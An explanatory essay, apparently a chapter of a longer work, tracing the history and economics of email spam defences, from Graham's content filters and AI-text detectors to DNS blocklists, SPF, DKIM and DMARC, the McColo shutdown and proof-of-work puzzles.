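Spam made up about 10% of email in 1998. *Stopping Spam*, by Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, put the share at more than two thirds by 2005, and estimates for 2007 went as high as 80%. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, reported 44.99% for 2025. Another company, Barracuda, estimates that one email in three is malicious or unwanted, according to Samaa TV's *Hackers are using AI to supercharge email attacks worldwide*. Companies see different mail and define spam differently, so the share has probably fallen since 2007, but by how much is uncertain.

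Estimates of how much spam reaches inboxes are less reliable, because a provider can't count the spam it failed to recognise unless users report it. In 2007, when essentially every provider had a filter, only a small fraction of spam was getting through. If 800 of every 1,000 incoming messages are spam and the filter misses 1% of the spam, 8 spam messages reach the inbox alongside 200 legitimate ones, so spam falls from 80% of the user's mail to about 4%.

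Graham also predicted that filters would make spammers give up. He estimated that spammers paid as little as $200 per million messages and got at best 15 responses per million, or about $13 a response. A filter that stopped 95% of the messages would raise that to about $267. But spam's share of email rose for several years as filters came into wide use. Sending had also become cheaper, because specialists infected home computers with malicious software and rented them to spammers, in one case for $3 a month each. Filters kept spam away from readers, but email providers still had to process it.

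### Why a sales pitch is easy to recognise

Graham based his case for filtering on the observation that spammers "have to deliver their message, whatever it is." They could change their addresses and reword their text, but they still had to sell something, and most people's ordinary mail isn't a series of sales pitches. If a filter forced spammers to tone down the pitch until it looked like ordinary mail, fewer people would respond. He expected future spam to consist of some neutral text and a link, and he soon received one such message from a stranger who claimed to have just finished a homepage, which turned out to advertise a pornographic site.

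The spam that his filter had trouble catching fits the same explanation. Messages that appeared to come from women inviting him to look at a dating profile contained no sales talk. Offers of contract programming from Bulgaria were full of words that his colleagues used. Both kinds were hard to filter because they overlapped with the mail he wanted, not because they were technically clever.

Fraud depends on the victim doing something, so a filter can still check what the email asks for. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) analysed emails that tried to trick people into giving up passwords or money, including a collection covering 2015 to 2025. The themes and the organisations impersonated changed over the decade, but the most common request was still to follow a link. A provider can examine that link however the surrounding text is written.

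A message can influence opinion without calling for any action. Suppose someone wants a town's residents to believe that their neighbours oppose a new bus lane. A comment such as "I drive that road every morning and this will be chaos" can help persuade them just by being read. It contains no price or link, and a resident who really does drive that road might write the same words. Graham would have called a mass mailing of such comments spam, since he defined spam as unsolicited automated email, whether or not it was commercial. But his filter detected the vocabulary of selling, which was a good substitute for detecting automation as long as most automated mail was sent to sell something.

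Spam that seeks attention is similar, because a reply under a popular post only has to be seen. Montti reported in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) that the social network X spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam, including how the spam was evolving and how X was countering it. Gmail's engineers had described the same kind of contest nearly two decades earlier, with spam campaigns that could change by the hour.

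### Spam that a language model wrote

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago working with Barracuda, provides the best measurement of generated spam. The researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious or unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The emails weren't labelled as human or generated, so the researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure their detectors' false alarm rate. By April 2025, at least 51% of the spam was generated. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, the figure was 14%. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* gives a higher estimate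 of 83% for phishing in general, but ITPro took it from the security company Kaseya, which was citing other industry research.

The generated emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others. Some were reworded versions of one another, which Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) compares to marketers testing several versions of an advertisement. The generated emails were no more urgent in tone, and the researchers concluded that attackers were mostly using AI to polish their English, not to change their tactics. Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025) reports that one of the researchers, Asaf Cidon of Columbia, was not worried about generated spam as long as it remained text.

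There is some basis for his calm, because Barracuda's systems had caught all the emails in the study, and a filter can recognise an advertisement for pills even when it is fluently written. But a study of caught emails could not measure how much generated mail had slipped past. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which older filters, including Gmail's, SpamAssassin and simpler statistical classifiers, detected substantially fewer phishing emails after a language model had rephrased them. In several comparisons, though, language models themselves recognised spam and phishing at least as well as purpose-trained systems, presumably because they can respond to what the sender is asking for as well as to the choice of words.

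Personalisation may be a bigger change than fluency. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested emails on 7,700 participants, using their email addresses to find information about them on the web and a language model to write to each one individually. The personalised emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. It made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so the information about the recipient must have caused most of the increase. Strangers had trouble getting past Graham's filter partly because they didn't know to mention Lisp, but a program that looks up each recipient can find such words for almost nothing.

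### Why no detector can fully separate human and generated text

If a filter can no longer identify unwanted messages from their wording, it might look for signs that a machine wrote them. This would sort messages by their origin rather than by whether the recipient wants them. For example, a sincere job application letter that the applicant asked a model to correct could pass a spam filter but be flagged by a detector of generated text.

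Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the mathematical limit. Imagine every text that a person might write in some setting, with the probability of each, and the same for a model. The distance between these two distributions, called the total variation, runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if no text could come from both. If human and generated texts are equally common, even a perfect detector that knows both distributions has an average error of at least

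½ × (1 − total variation)

A toy case shows why. Suppose people and a model write equal numbers of posts, in only two styles, plain and polished. People write polished posts 30% of the time and the model does so 70% of the time. The total variation is 0.4, and the best rule, which labels polished posts generated and plain posts human, is wrong 30% of the time. Now suppose people start writing polished posts 60% of the time, perhaps because they have read so much generated text. The total variation falls to 0.1, and the same rule is wrong 45% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. No program can do better, because a post's style is the only evidence of who wrote it.

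Real texts contain much more information than that, and a longer one usually gives a detector more evidence, so the formula doesn't mean that detection always fails. But detection depends on a difference between generated and human writing, and that difference shrinks when people paraphrase the output or train models to write more like humans. Spam filters had an advantage here, because spammers lost customers when they made their pitches more like ordinary mail, whereas someone who makes a generated comment sound more human loses nothing by it.

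Some detectors are already unreliable on short texts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) measured how often a detector gave a generated comment a higher score than a human one, where 50% would be chance. The figure was 79% for comments from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and 66%, 59% and 55% for three other models. Posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 scored almost the same as those from 2021 and 2022, which could mean that Reddit had little generated text or that the detector missed it.

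People do no better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which participants mistook generated text for human writing 77% of the time.

### What a small error rate does to a community

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, 5% of them AI-generated. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which is far better than the detectors performed on Reddit comments.

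| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated posts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Human posts | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| All posts | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The forum accuses 640 authors, 190 of them (about 30%) falsely. If only 1% of the posts were generated, the same detector would lead it to accuse 288 authors, 198 of them falsely. The better a community is at keeping generated posts out, the less its moderators can trust each accusation. Detectors that report "98% AI-generated" hide this problem, since readers will naturally take the number as the chance that the author used AI. Schnell points out that the number may be only a converted score, or that the detector's makers may have calibrated it on a collection where half the texts were generated.

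Errors of this kind are much easier to correct in a survey. A researcher who knew the detector's error rates could subtract the 2% false-positive rate from the 6.4% of posts flagged, divide by the difference between the detection and false-positive rates (0.90 − 0.02), and recover the true figure of 5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a more elaborate version of this correction to estimate that about one in four web pages open to automated collection had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Without the correction, the detector would have reported substantially more AI text than the corrected estimate, even before commercial language models existed. But moderators who learn from the correction that probably 190 of the 640 accusations are false still can't tell which ones.

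Detectors also make more mistakes with some writers than with others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as generated, and 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors relied partly on predictable wording as a sign of generated text, and people writing in a second language often use common words and familiar constructions. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. Schnell contrasts this with a later study of essays for a graduate admissions test, in which purpose-built detectors separated human from generated essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. So the bias isn't inevitable, but that result came from a standardised test, and forum posts vary much more in subject,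 length and style.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found a smaller disparity when it ran nearly 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector designed for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The exact gap deserves little weight because the detector is old and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-generated.

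AskHistorians, a Reddit community where volunteers with expertise answer questions about history, shows more clearly how these errors affect people. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026), written by a researcher of online communities who is also one of its moderators, reports that members increasingly accuse each other of being bots or using AI. The community does get bots, but they are rarely the ones accused. The target is more often a real person with expertise, in one case a famous historian who had taken part for years. People learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are accused disproportionately often. Moderators delete the public accusations, but they have also banned real people by mistake. Despite an appeals process, some of those wrongly flagged have left the community.

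Gilbert gives no count of these cases. She estimates that about 5% of Reddit's content is generated, which matches the example above. Earlier work summarised in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) put the figure at around 2.5% of posts up to July 2024. At either level, even a moderator with an excellent detector would regularly accuse innocent people, and AskHistorians' members rely on intuition.

Their intuition may be getting worse. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed a Reddit group whose members guess whether media are real or generated. The odds that the group would call a real item fake rose by about 16% a month, while its accuracy on generated items improved at a similar rate. This suggests that the group's suspicion of all media grew more than its skill.

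AskHistorians has an older rule that avoids the problem. Long before ChatGPT, its moderators deleted short answers, jokes and bare links, because Reddit's voting system rewards whoever posts first and a thorough answer takes time to write. Moderators can apply that standard without deciding who or what wrote an answer. But they have to read it with some knowledge of the subject, and a model can produce long, plausible answers faster than historians can check them. Schnell suggests questioning the supposed author, as a teacher might ask a student to defend an essay, but on a forum the reply could be generated too. The famous historian's long record of taking part in the community was better evidence, and the accusers could have looked it up.

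## Identifying the sending server: blocklists, SPF, DKIM and DMARC

A mail server can also check an unfamiliar sender's record before it reads the message. Every computer on the internet has an IP address, a number that other computers use to reach it. Anyone can type a false name into the "From" line, but the IP address of a connecting computer is hard to fake, because the two computers must exchange several replies before any mail is sent, and replies to a false address would go elsewhere.

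In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. At first they distributed it to network operators who wanted to block all traffic from those addresses. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) recounts that many administrators wanted to refuse only the email, so Rand and Vixie published the list through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Their list became the core of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). Others soon started competing lists, and the best known came to be Spamhaus, a volunteer project founded in 1998.

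### How a server checks a blocklist

Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, and the receiving server uses a blocklist called bad.example.com. The server reverses the four parts of the address, adds the name of the list, and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com in the DNS. If the address is on the list, the DNS returns an answer, by convention 127.0.0.2. If it isn't, no such name exists and the server continues processing the message. The list can also include a short reason for the entry, which the server often returns to the sender when it refuses the message.

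Some servers refuse mail as soon as one list returns an answer, while others add the result to a score. Either way, as Levine warns, an administrator who uses a list is "entrusting part of his or her server management" to the people who run it. A few operators shut down their lists by listing every address on the internet, which could cause servers that still relied on them to refuse all mail. To guard against this, every list must contain the test address 127.0.0.2 and must never contain 127.0.0.1. A server that checks both can detect when a list has become empty or started matching every address.

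Servers usually query a blocklist for each incoming message, so the list's operator can also use these queries to estimate how much mail an address is sending around the world.

### Getting onto a list, and off it

Each blocklist operator decides which IP addresses to list. Many run spamtraps, email addresses that no person uses, so any mail they receive is almost certainly unsolicited. Some list open relays, which are misconfigured servers that pass on mail for anyone, or computers infected with malicious software. Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist covers IP addresses that shouldn't deliver mail directly to other people's servers, such as those of most home broadband customers. A hobbyist who runs a mail server at home can therefore be on a blocklist without having sent spam.

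Chris Lewis, who had cancelled spam on Usenet, later co-wrote *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), a guide for the operators of these lists and the administrators who rely on them. According to Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012), operators should make their criteria for listing and delisting easy to find and respond quickly to removal requests. Administrators should avoid lists that charge for delisting, since their operators can profit from their own mistakes. Being fair is still hard for operators, because nearly everyone on a list, including spammers, insists that the listing is an error.

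Listing a whole range of addresses does the most damage to bystanders. A spammer who rents several addresses from one provider can switch to another once the first is listed, so a blocklist operator may list the provider's entire block. If three customers of a small provider are sending spam and the operator lists all 256 of its addresses, up to 253 other customers may have their mail rejected. Listing the whole block also pressures the provider to remove the spammers, much as the Usenet Death Penalty did. An early IETF draft of the guide accepted that operators might cause "collateral damage" on purpose, but required them to disclose it.

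*Mystery Meat revisited* (Lueg, Huang and Twidale, 2007) reported some evidence that blocking mail by its apparent origin made access to email less equal. A person in a country with few internet providers, for example, can't easily switch to a provider with a better reputation. The paper called the result "digital redlining", after the American lenders who refused mortgages to whole neighbourhoods.

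### The McColo shutdown

By the mid-2000s most spam came from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Blocklist operators had to find hundreds of thousands of these machines one at a time. The botnets had far fewer control servers, and many of those were at one hosting company in California, McColo.

On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the Washington Post showed them what McColo's customers were doing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that six major botnets lost contact with their control servers and that spam immediately fell around the world, by some reports to a third of its previous level. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put the drop in attempted deliveries at about 60%. Four days later, McColo reconnected through a reseller for only a few hours, and the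 infected machines began sending spam again. This makes McColo much better evidence of cause and effect than the Usenet cancellers' strike, because the botnets' spam stopped and restarted with their control servers.

Other estimates of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suggested that the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of the botnets' mail. Clayton's records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support this explanation. The number of messages its blocklists rejected fell by a larger percentage than total spam, so the remaining spam was harder for blocklists to catch. Another crude check, refusing mail to nonexistent addresses, had stopped up to 900,000 messages on some days and now stopped about 50,000. Users whose providers already had good blocklists might hardly have noticed the loss of the world's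 largest source of spam.

Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to recover, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), based on mail to more than 50,000 businesses, reported that volume was back to its old level by the second half of March. It had grown by an average of 1.2% a day since the start of the year, fast enough to double in about 58 days. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that 87% of the regions that sent spam had sent less for a time, but that total volume had recovered.

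Later shutdowns achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that spam recovered in less than a month after the provider 3FN was closed, and in two days after Real Host was. Security companies and governments then attacked the botnets directly, crippling Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and disrupting several others. In the first quarter of 2010 spam was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier. Google was selling a filtering service and had a reason to play down the alternatives, but its explanation that a spammer who lost one botnet could rent another is plausible.

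Blocklists had the same weakness, because a spammer with access to infected computers could always get new IP addresses. IP addresses also caused trouble for honest senders, since a company that moved its mail to a new server might get an address with no record, or with a bad one left by the previous user. An organization such as a bank or university usually keeps its domain name much longer than an IP address. But in the 1990s a receiving server could not check whether a message that named a domain was connected to that domain.

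### One message, three checks

Suppose a museum with the domain museum.example sends its newsletter to Ben from a server at 192.0.2.10. The museum's name appears in both the "From" line and the return address, which Ben normally doesn't see.

Ben's server starts with SPF (Sender Policy Framework), which dates from 2003. The server takes the domain from the return address and looks in the DNS for that domain's list of authorised servers. The museum has published the line "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all", which means that only this address may send its mail. The connecting address matches, so the message passes.

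SPF has a large gap, though. A forger can put forger.example in the return address, authorise his own server for that domain, and still write the museum's name in the "From" line. The message passes because SPF doesn't check the "From" line, which is the one Ben reads. Some organisations also authorise far more servers than they use, often including large address ranges that belong to a hosting company.

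The second check, DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), uses a digital signature. The museum's server computes a short code from the message body, signs that code together with the "From" line and other chosen headers, and attaches the signature and the name of the signing domain. Ben's server fetches the museum's public key from the DNS and uses it to verify the signature.

Usenet's designers had given up on signatures because they couldn't tell whether a key labelled "Berkeley" belonged to Berkeley. DKIM avoids this problem by having the receiver look up the key in the domain's own DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain should be able to change. This required no new authority to issue certificates, because domain registrars already kept track of who controlled each domain. But a forger who controls forger.example can sign messages with its key, and the signature will be valid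 for forger.example.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects both checks to the name Ben sees. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current standard, define a pass roughly as follows:

DMARC pass = (SPF pass and SPF domain matches "From" domain) or (DKIM pass and DKIM domain matches "From" domain)

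In "relaxed" matching, the two names need only belong to the same organisation, so a newsletter signed by news.museum.example would match museum.example. "Strict" matching requires the names to be identical.

The museum also publishes a DMARC record to tell receivers what it would like done with messages that fail. As SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* explains, the museum can ask receivers to deliver these messages anyway (p=none), mark them as spam (p=quarantine) or reject them (p=reject). Receivers don't have to comply. They can also send the museum daily summaries of the mail that used its name, which may reveal forgers or a ticketing company that the museum hired but forgot to authorise.

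| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter, sent directly to Ben | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A forgery with the museum in the "From" line, sent and signed through forger.example | Pass, for forger.example | Pass, for forger.example | Fail |
| The newsletter, forwarded unchanged from Ben's old university address | Usually fail | Pass | Pass |
| A curator's post to a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
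| A fraud from museum-tickets.example, a domain the fraudster owns | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the last case the fraudster gives his real domain and relies on Ben not to notice that it's the wrong one. DMARC also doesn't check the display name, so a message can show "The Museum" above an unrelated address. And because DMARC authenticates domains, not people, a message from a stolen Gmail account passes just as the owner's messages do.

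### Forwarding and mailing lists

Universities often let graduates keep an address that forwards to their current one. When the museum writes to Ben's university address, the university's server forwards the message from an IP address that isn't on the museum's list. SPF therefore fails, unless the university replaces the return address with its own, in which case SPF passes for the university's domain instead of the museum's. The DKIM signature usually survives because the message itself hasn't changed. Herr and Levine therefore say that domain owners who ask receivers to reject failing mail must sign their mail and must not rely on SPF alone.

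Mailing lists cause more trouble. A list resends each post to its subscribers from its own server, with its own return address, and often adds a footer or puts the list's name in the subject line. These edits break the author's DKIM signature. SPF passes, but only for the list's domain, which doesn't match the author's domain in the "From" line, so DMARC fails.

This mattered little while only banks and similar companies asked receivers to reject failing mail, because banks rarely post to mailing lists. In April 2014 Yahoo, and then AOL, began asking receivers to reject any failing mail that claimed to come from their users. The companies had good reason to do this, since spammers had been using stolen address books to send messages that seemed to come from people's friends. But when a Yahoo user posted to a list, many subscribers' servers refused the post. The list software treated these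 refusals as a sign that the subscribers' addresses no longer worked, and could unsubscribe them automatically.

List operators responded by changing the "From" line. Some lists put their own address there, and others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Every post then passes DMARC, but subscribers may have trouble seeing who wrote it. DMARC was meant to make the "From" line more trustworthy, but it led honest intermediaries to falsify it. Engineers have spent a decade on ways to avoid this, including the Authenticated Received Chain, in which each intermediary signs a record of the checks it made, but none is in wide use.

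The 2026 standard says that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not ask for rejection, and it forbids receivers from rejecting a message solely because the domain requested it. It also notes that few receivers take such precautions and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that."

### Why authentication helped although spammers used it

Authentication did not stop spam, although some early supporters had hoped it would. A spammer could register a domain for a few dollars and publish an SPF record in minutes, while a large company first had to find every department and contractor that sent mail in its name. In 2004 the security company CipherTrust reported that, in the traffic it handled, about a third more spam than legitimate mail passed SPF checks, so a server that treated a pass as a sign of good mail would have favoured spammers.

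A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name, so the receiver can check the domain's reputation and count the message towards it. Herr and Levine state explicitly that a pass doesn't indicate the value of the message or the character of the owner. A failed message shouldn't count against the domain, because the owner may have had nothing to do with it. NoCeM issuers on Usenet built up trust in their keys much as domains build reputations.

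Before authentication, a bank's reputation was of little use to a mail filter, because any forger could use the bank's name. In 2008 Gmail began discarding any message sent under the name of PayPal or eBay without a valid signature. This worked because the two companies had agreed to sign all their mail, so a missing signature was strong evidence of fraud. The check did not depend on how convincing the text was, so a forgery written by a language model today would also fail it.

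Authentication is much less effective against senders who don't need a good reputation. A spammer can abandon a domain once its reputation is ruined and register another, so receivers have to be wary of any domain they haven't seen before. A neighbourhood association's new domain looks much like a spammer's, and its first messages may go to the spam folder for that reason alone.

### From option to requirement

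For years most email was authenticated even though most domains were not fully set up for it, because large senders had set up authentication and the many small ones had not. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found in 2015 that 94% of the messages arriving at Gmail passed SPF, DKIM or both. But among the mail domains of the million most popular websites, only 47% had published an SPF record and about 1% a DMARC record.

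Small senders had little reason to adopt authentication. Setting it up took time, a mistake could block their own mail, and the benefit went largely to recipients. Receivers couldn't refuse unauthenticated mail while so much of it was legitimate. A small provider that tried would have lost messages its users wanted, and those users would have blamed the provider.

Gmail was big enough to make senders change. In October 2023 Google announced that from February 2024 anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and that the domain verified by at least one of SPF and DKIM would have to match the "From" domain. Bulk senders of marketing mail also had to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. EmailLabs, which sends mail for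 businesses, says the change turned DMARC from a best practice into a baseline requirement.

Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, with the same daily threshold for mail to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. It had planned to send non-compliant messages to the junk folder at first, but decided shortly before the deadline to reject them. In November 2025 Google began to delay or reject more of the mail that broke its rules.

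Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after its rules took effect, a reduction of 265 billion messages in 2024. The rules clearly changed what senders did, but this figure doesn't measure how much less fraud people received. The drop covers legitimate senders who published their records as well as forgers who gave up, and a spammer who set up authentication properly would also have contributed to it.

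Spam's overall share of email hardly changed. Kaspersky estimated it at 45.6% in 2023 and 47.27% in 2024, and its 2025 estimate was less than one percentage point below the 2023 figure. These figures don't show whether the rules protected readers, because Kaspersky was estimating what spammers sent, and filters may have sorted it better with more domains to judge. They do suggest that compulsory authentication, like content filtering before it, left spammers with enough reason to keep sending.

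Bulk senders could also satisfy the rules with a DMARC record set to p=none, which requests no special treatment of forgeries. This was a sensible first step, because the daily reports let a domain's owner find forgotten mail systems before adopting a policy that could get those systems' messages rejected. Herr and Levine advise domains with ordinary users to spend at least a month at p=none and another at p=quarantine before they consider p=reject. An owner who stops at p=none meets the big providers' requirement but does little to stop others from using the domain's name.

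DMARC became a formal internet standard only on May 19, 2026, more than two years after Google and Yahoo began requiring it. The 2015 version was "informational", and Misle (2026), in *DMARCbis is now an IETF Proposed Standard*, says it left ambiguities that vendors resolved differently. The new version keeps the basic check but changes how a receiver works out which domain names belong to the same organisation. It also adds a simple test mode, which replaces the option to apply a policy to a percentage of messages.

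### Who can challenge a filter

Three companies could set terms for nearly every bulk sender because so many people had moved their email to them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, argue that this concentration was politically harmful. They compare spam filtering with three other technologies meant to act for users: ad blockers, recommendation systems and automated investment advice. They conclude that people's inboxes improved substantially, while the ability to mount organised challenges to filtering decisions collapsed.

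By one account, the operators of early blocklists argued in public about whom to list, on what grounds, and what right of appeal listed senders should have. Any mail administrator could take part, and some listed senders went to court. When botnets made spam harder to identify, filtering came to depend on data about user behaviour and traffic that only large providers had. Industry coordination moved to the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), which restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings. Most senders affected by its recommendations cannot take part.

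Gamba and colleagues mention that the older system blocked whole regions, and they don't claim it was fair. But people could at least see the listings they objected to and take their case to a competing list's operator or a mail administrator. The evidence for a collapse is weaker than the evidence for this change in institutions. It comes from histories and an ethnographic study of the anti-spam community, which include no figures on how many disputes senders won before and after the change, or how many legitimate messages each system blocked.

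There is also a strong argument that good filtering needed scale. Suppose an infected computer sends 10,000 messages a day to randomly chosen mailboxes. A provider with 30% of the world's mailboxes receives about 3,000 of them and can recognise the machine within minutes. A company with a millionth of the world's mailboxes receives one about every hundred days. Size also helped large providers keep their content filters up to date.

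Small servers could, however, share what they saw through blocklists. The British provider in Clayton's study combined Spamhaus's data with a content filter from an outside company, Cloudmark, so it benefited from other people's observations without being large itself. Data on individual users' behaviour, such as which messages they open or report, is harder to share, and European privacy law restricts sharing it further. Publishing a filter's criteria would also help spammers. Herr and Levine observe that even a short rejection notice involves a trade-off, because a reason that helps an honest sender fix a fault can also help an attacker get through next time.

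Gamba and colleagues write that whether inboxes could have improved without the loss of outside challenge is "a causal question the cases do not settle." They add that their cases don't support the idea that good performance requires central control, and point to uBlock Origin, an ad blocker whose community-maintained lists block more advertising than Google's built-in filter in Chrome. That comparison doesn't transfer easily to email, because anyone who visits a web page can see which domains its advertisements come from, while most of a spam campaign arrives in mailboxes that outsiders can't read. In their own history of filtering, they say that it came to need data available only to large providers, which supports the argument that good filtering depends on scale.

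Large providers didn't necessarily have to disclose so little about individual filtering decisions. If a provider's classifier puts an authenticated message in the spam folder, the sender usually receives no notice. But when a server refuses mail because of a blocklist, the sender often receives the name of the list and the reason for the entry, and can ask the list's operator for removal.

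## Making a flood cost more than it earns

Filters, blocklists and authentication help a mail server tell unwanted mail from the rest. Charging senders doesn't require the server to make that distinction. Spam pays as long as the expected profit from one more message exceeds the cost of sending it. Filters reduce the expected profit by keeping advertisements away from readers. Other defences are meant to raise the cost of sending or cut off the seller's income.

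### A puzzle for every message

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders should have to spend computing time on each email. The best-known version is hashcash, which the cryptographer Adam Back invented independently in 1997.

Suppose Ana writes to Ben. Her computer creates a line containing Ben's address, the date and a number, then computes the line's hash, a short, practically irreversible code like those used in Usenet's cancel-locks. If the hash doesn't begin with enough binary zeros, the computer changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so finding a hash that begins with k zeros takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and each further zero doubles the work.

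Ben's server can check the answer by computing a single hash. It also checks that the line contains Ben's address and a recent date, and that it hasn't already received the same answer. Ana therefore can't solve one puzzle and use the answer for a thousand recipients. The scheme doesn't depend on the wording of her message, so it would work as well against generated text as against identical copies.

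If a puzzle takes ten seconds, a computer running all day can send 86,400 / 10 = 8,640 messages. That is far more than Ana needs, but too few for a spammer with one computer. A spammer who controls 100,000 hijacked computers can still send 864 million messages a day, and the computers' owners pay for the electricity.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated what it would take to stop spam this way. They estimated that people sent 25 billion legitimate emails a day and spammers sent 47 billion. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, which they exempted because a list operator can't solve a separate puzzle for each subscriber.

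In their first calculation, Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers bought their own computers. A machine cost about $1 a day, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection, and a spammer would want to earn another dollar a day from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents a message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, 2,000 messages bring in $2, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per message to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

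The limit of 2,000 would be lower for people with slow machines. Spammers would buy fast machines, while everyone else would use what they already had. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a good desktop computer could take an hour or more on a handheld organiser. Dwork and others had designed puzzles that depended on memory speed, which varies less, but the fastest machines still solved them four times as quickly as the slowest. Even with these puzzles, the limit for someone with a slow machine would be about 500, only about eight times the average of 60.

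The second calculation assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines. This was plausible, since one virus, MyDoom, had infected 1 in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, a rate that would mean three million machines worldwide. To hold spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to limit each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day. Solving it would then take almost six minutes per message, and the limit would be only about four times what an average user sent.

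Many legitimate senders don't send mail at the average rate. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's records for about 50,000 of the provider's customers. The six-minute puzzle would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending all their mail, and the 43-second puzzle 0.62%. Measured by the hour, the puzzles would have inconvenienced 13% and 5% respectively, because many people switched on their computers only shortly before sending several messages.

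These results assume that the puzzle is the only defence against spam. With a million hijacked machines, a ten-second puzzle would have capped spam at 8.6 billion messages a day, more than 80% below its level at the time. That would still have left about one spam for every three legitimate messages. The best commercial filters were already doing better, letting through about six spams for every hundred legitimate messages. Combining the puzzle with such a filter would have reduced this to about one in a hundred, if the filter had kept catching the same share of spam.

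### Charging only some senders

Most replies to the paper tried to spare honest senders. Adam Back wrote in 2004 that he was using hashcash to reduce false positives, not as a condition of delivery. A solved puzzle would count in a message's favour, and the filter would treat a message without one as before. CAMRAM, a related project, was meant to bounce mail unless the sender provided hashcash, passed a test designed for humans or answered an automatic reply.

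In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring computational work only for messages that an ordinary filter already suspected. Another proposal was to give senders with a good reputation an easier puzzle. Both ideas reduce the work for most people, but they rely on a filter or a reputation system to decide who must do it, which is the kind of judgment the puzzle was meant to avoid. They make the most sense in doubtful cases, where a few minutes of computing is a milder penalty than the spam folder.

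Laurie and Clayton had anticipated such hybrids and expected them to be complex and fragile. Five years later, *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2009) mentioned that its author had never seen a full refutation of their paper.

In a 2018 mailing-list discussion, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton recalled the optimism of 2004, when Bill Gates was claiming that the spam problem would soon be solved. Another participant had read the paper as describing a way for spammers to get round the puzzle. Clayton replied that this missed the point, which was that a puzzle can't distinguish good senders from spammers, since it shows only that some computer did some work.

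Hashcash never became common in email. Bitcoin later adopted the same kind of puzzle, and companies now build chips that compute its hashes far faster than a laptop can. A simple hash puzzle would therefore put ordinary senders at a much greater disadvantage against spammers today than in 2004.

### What one spam campaign earned

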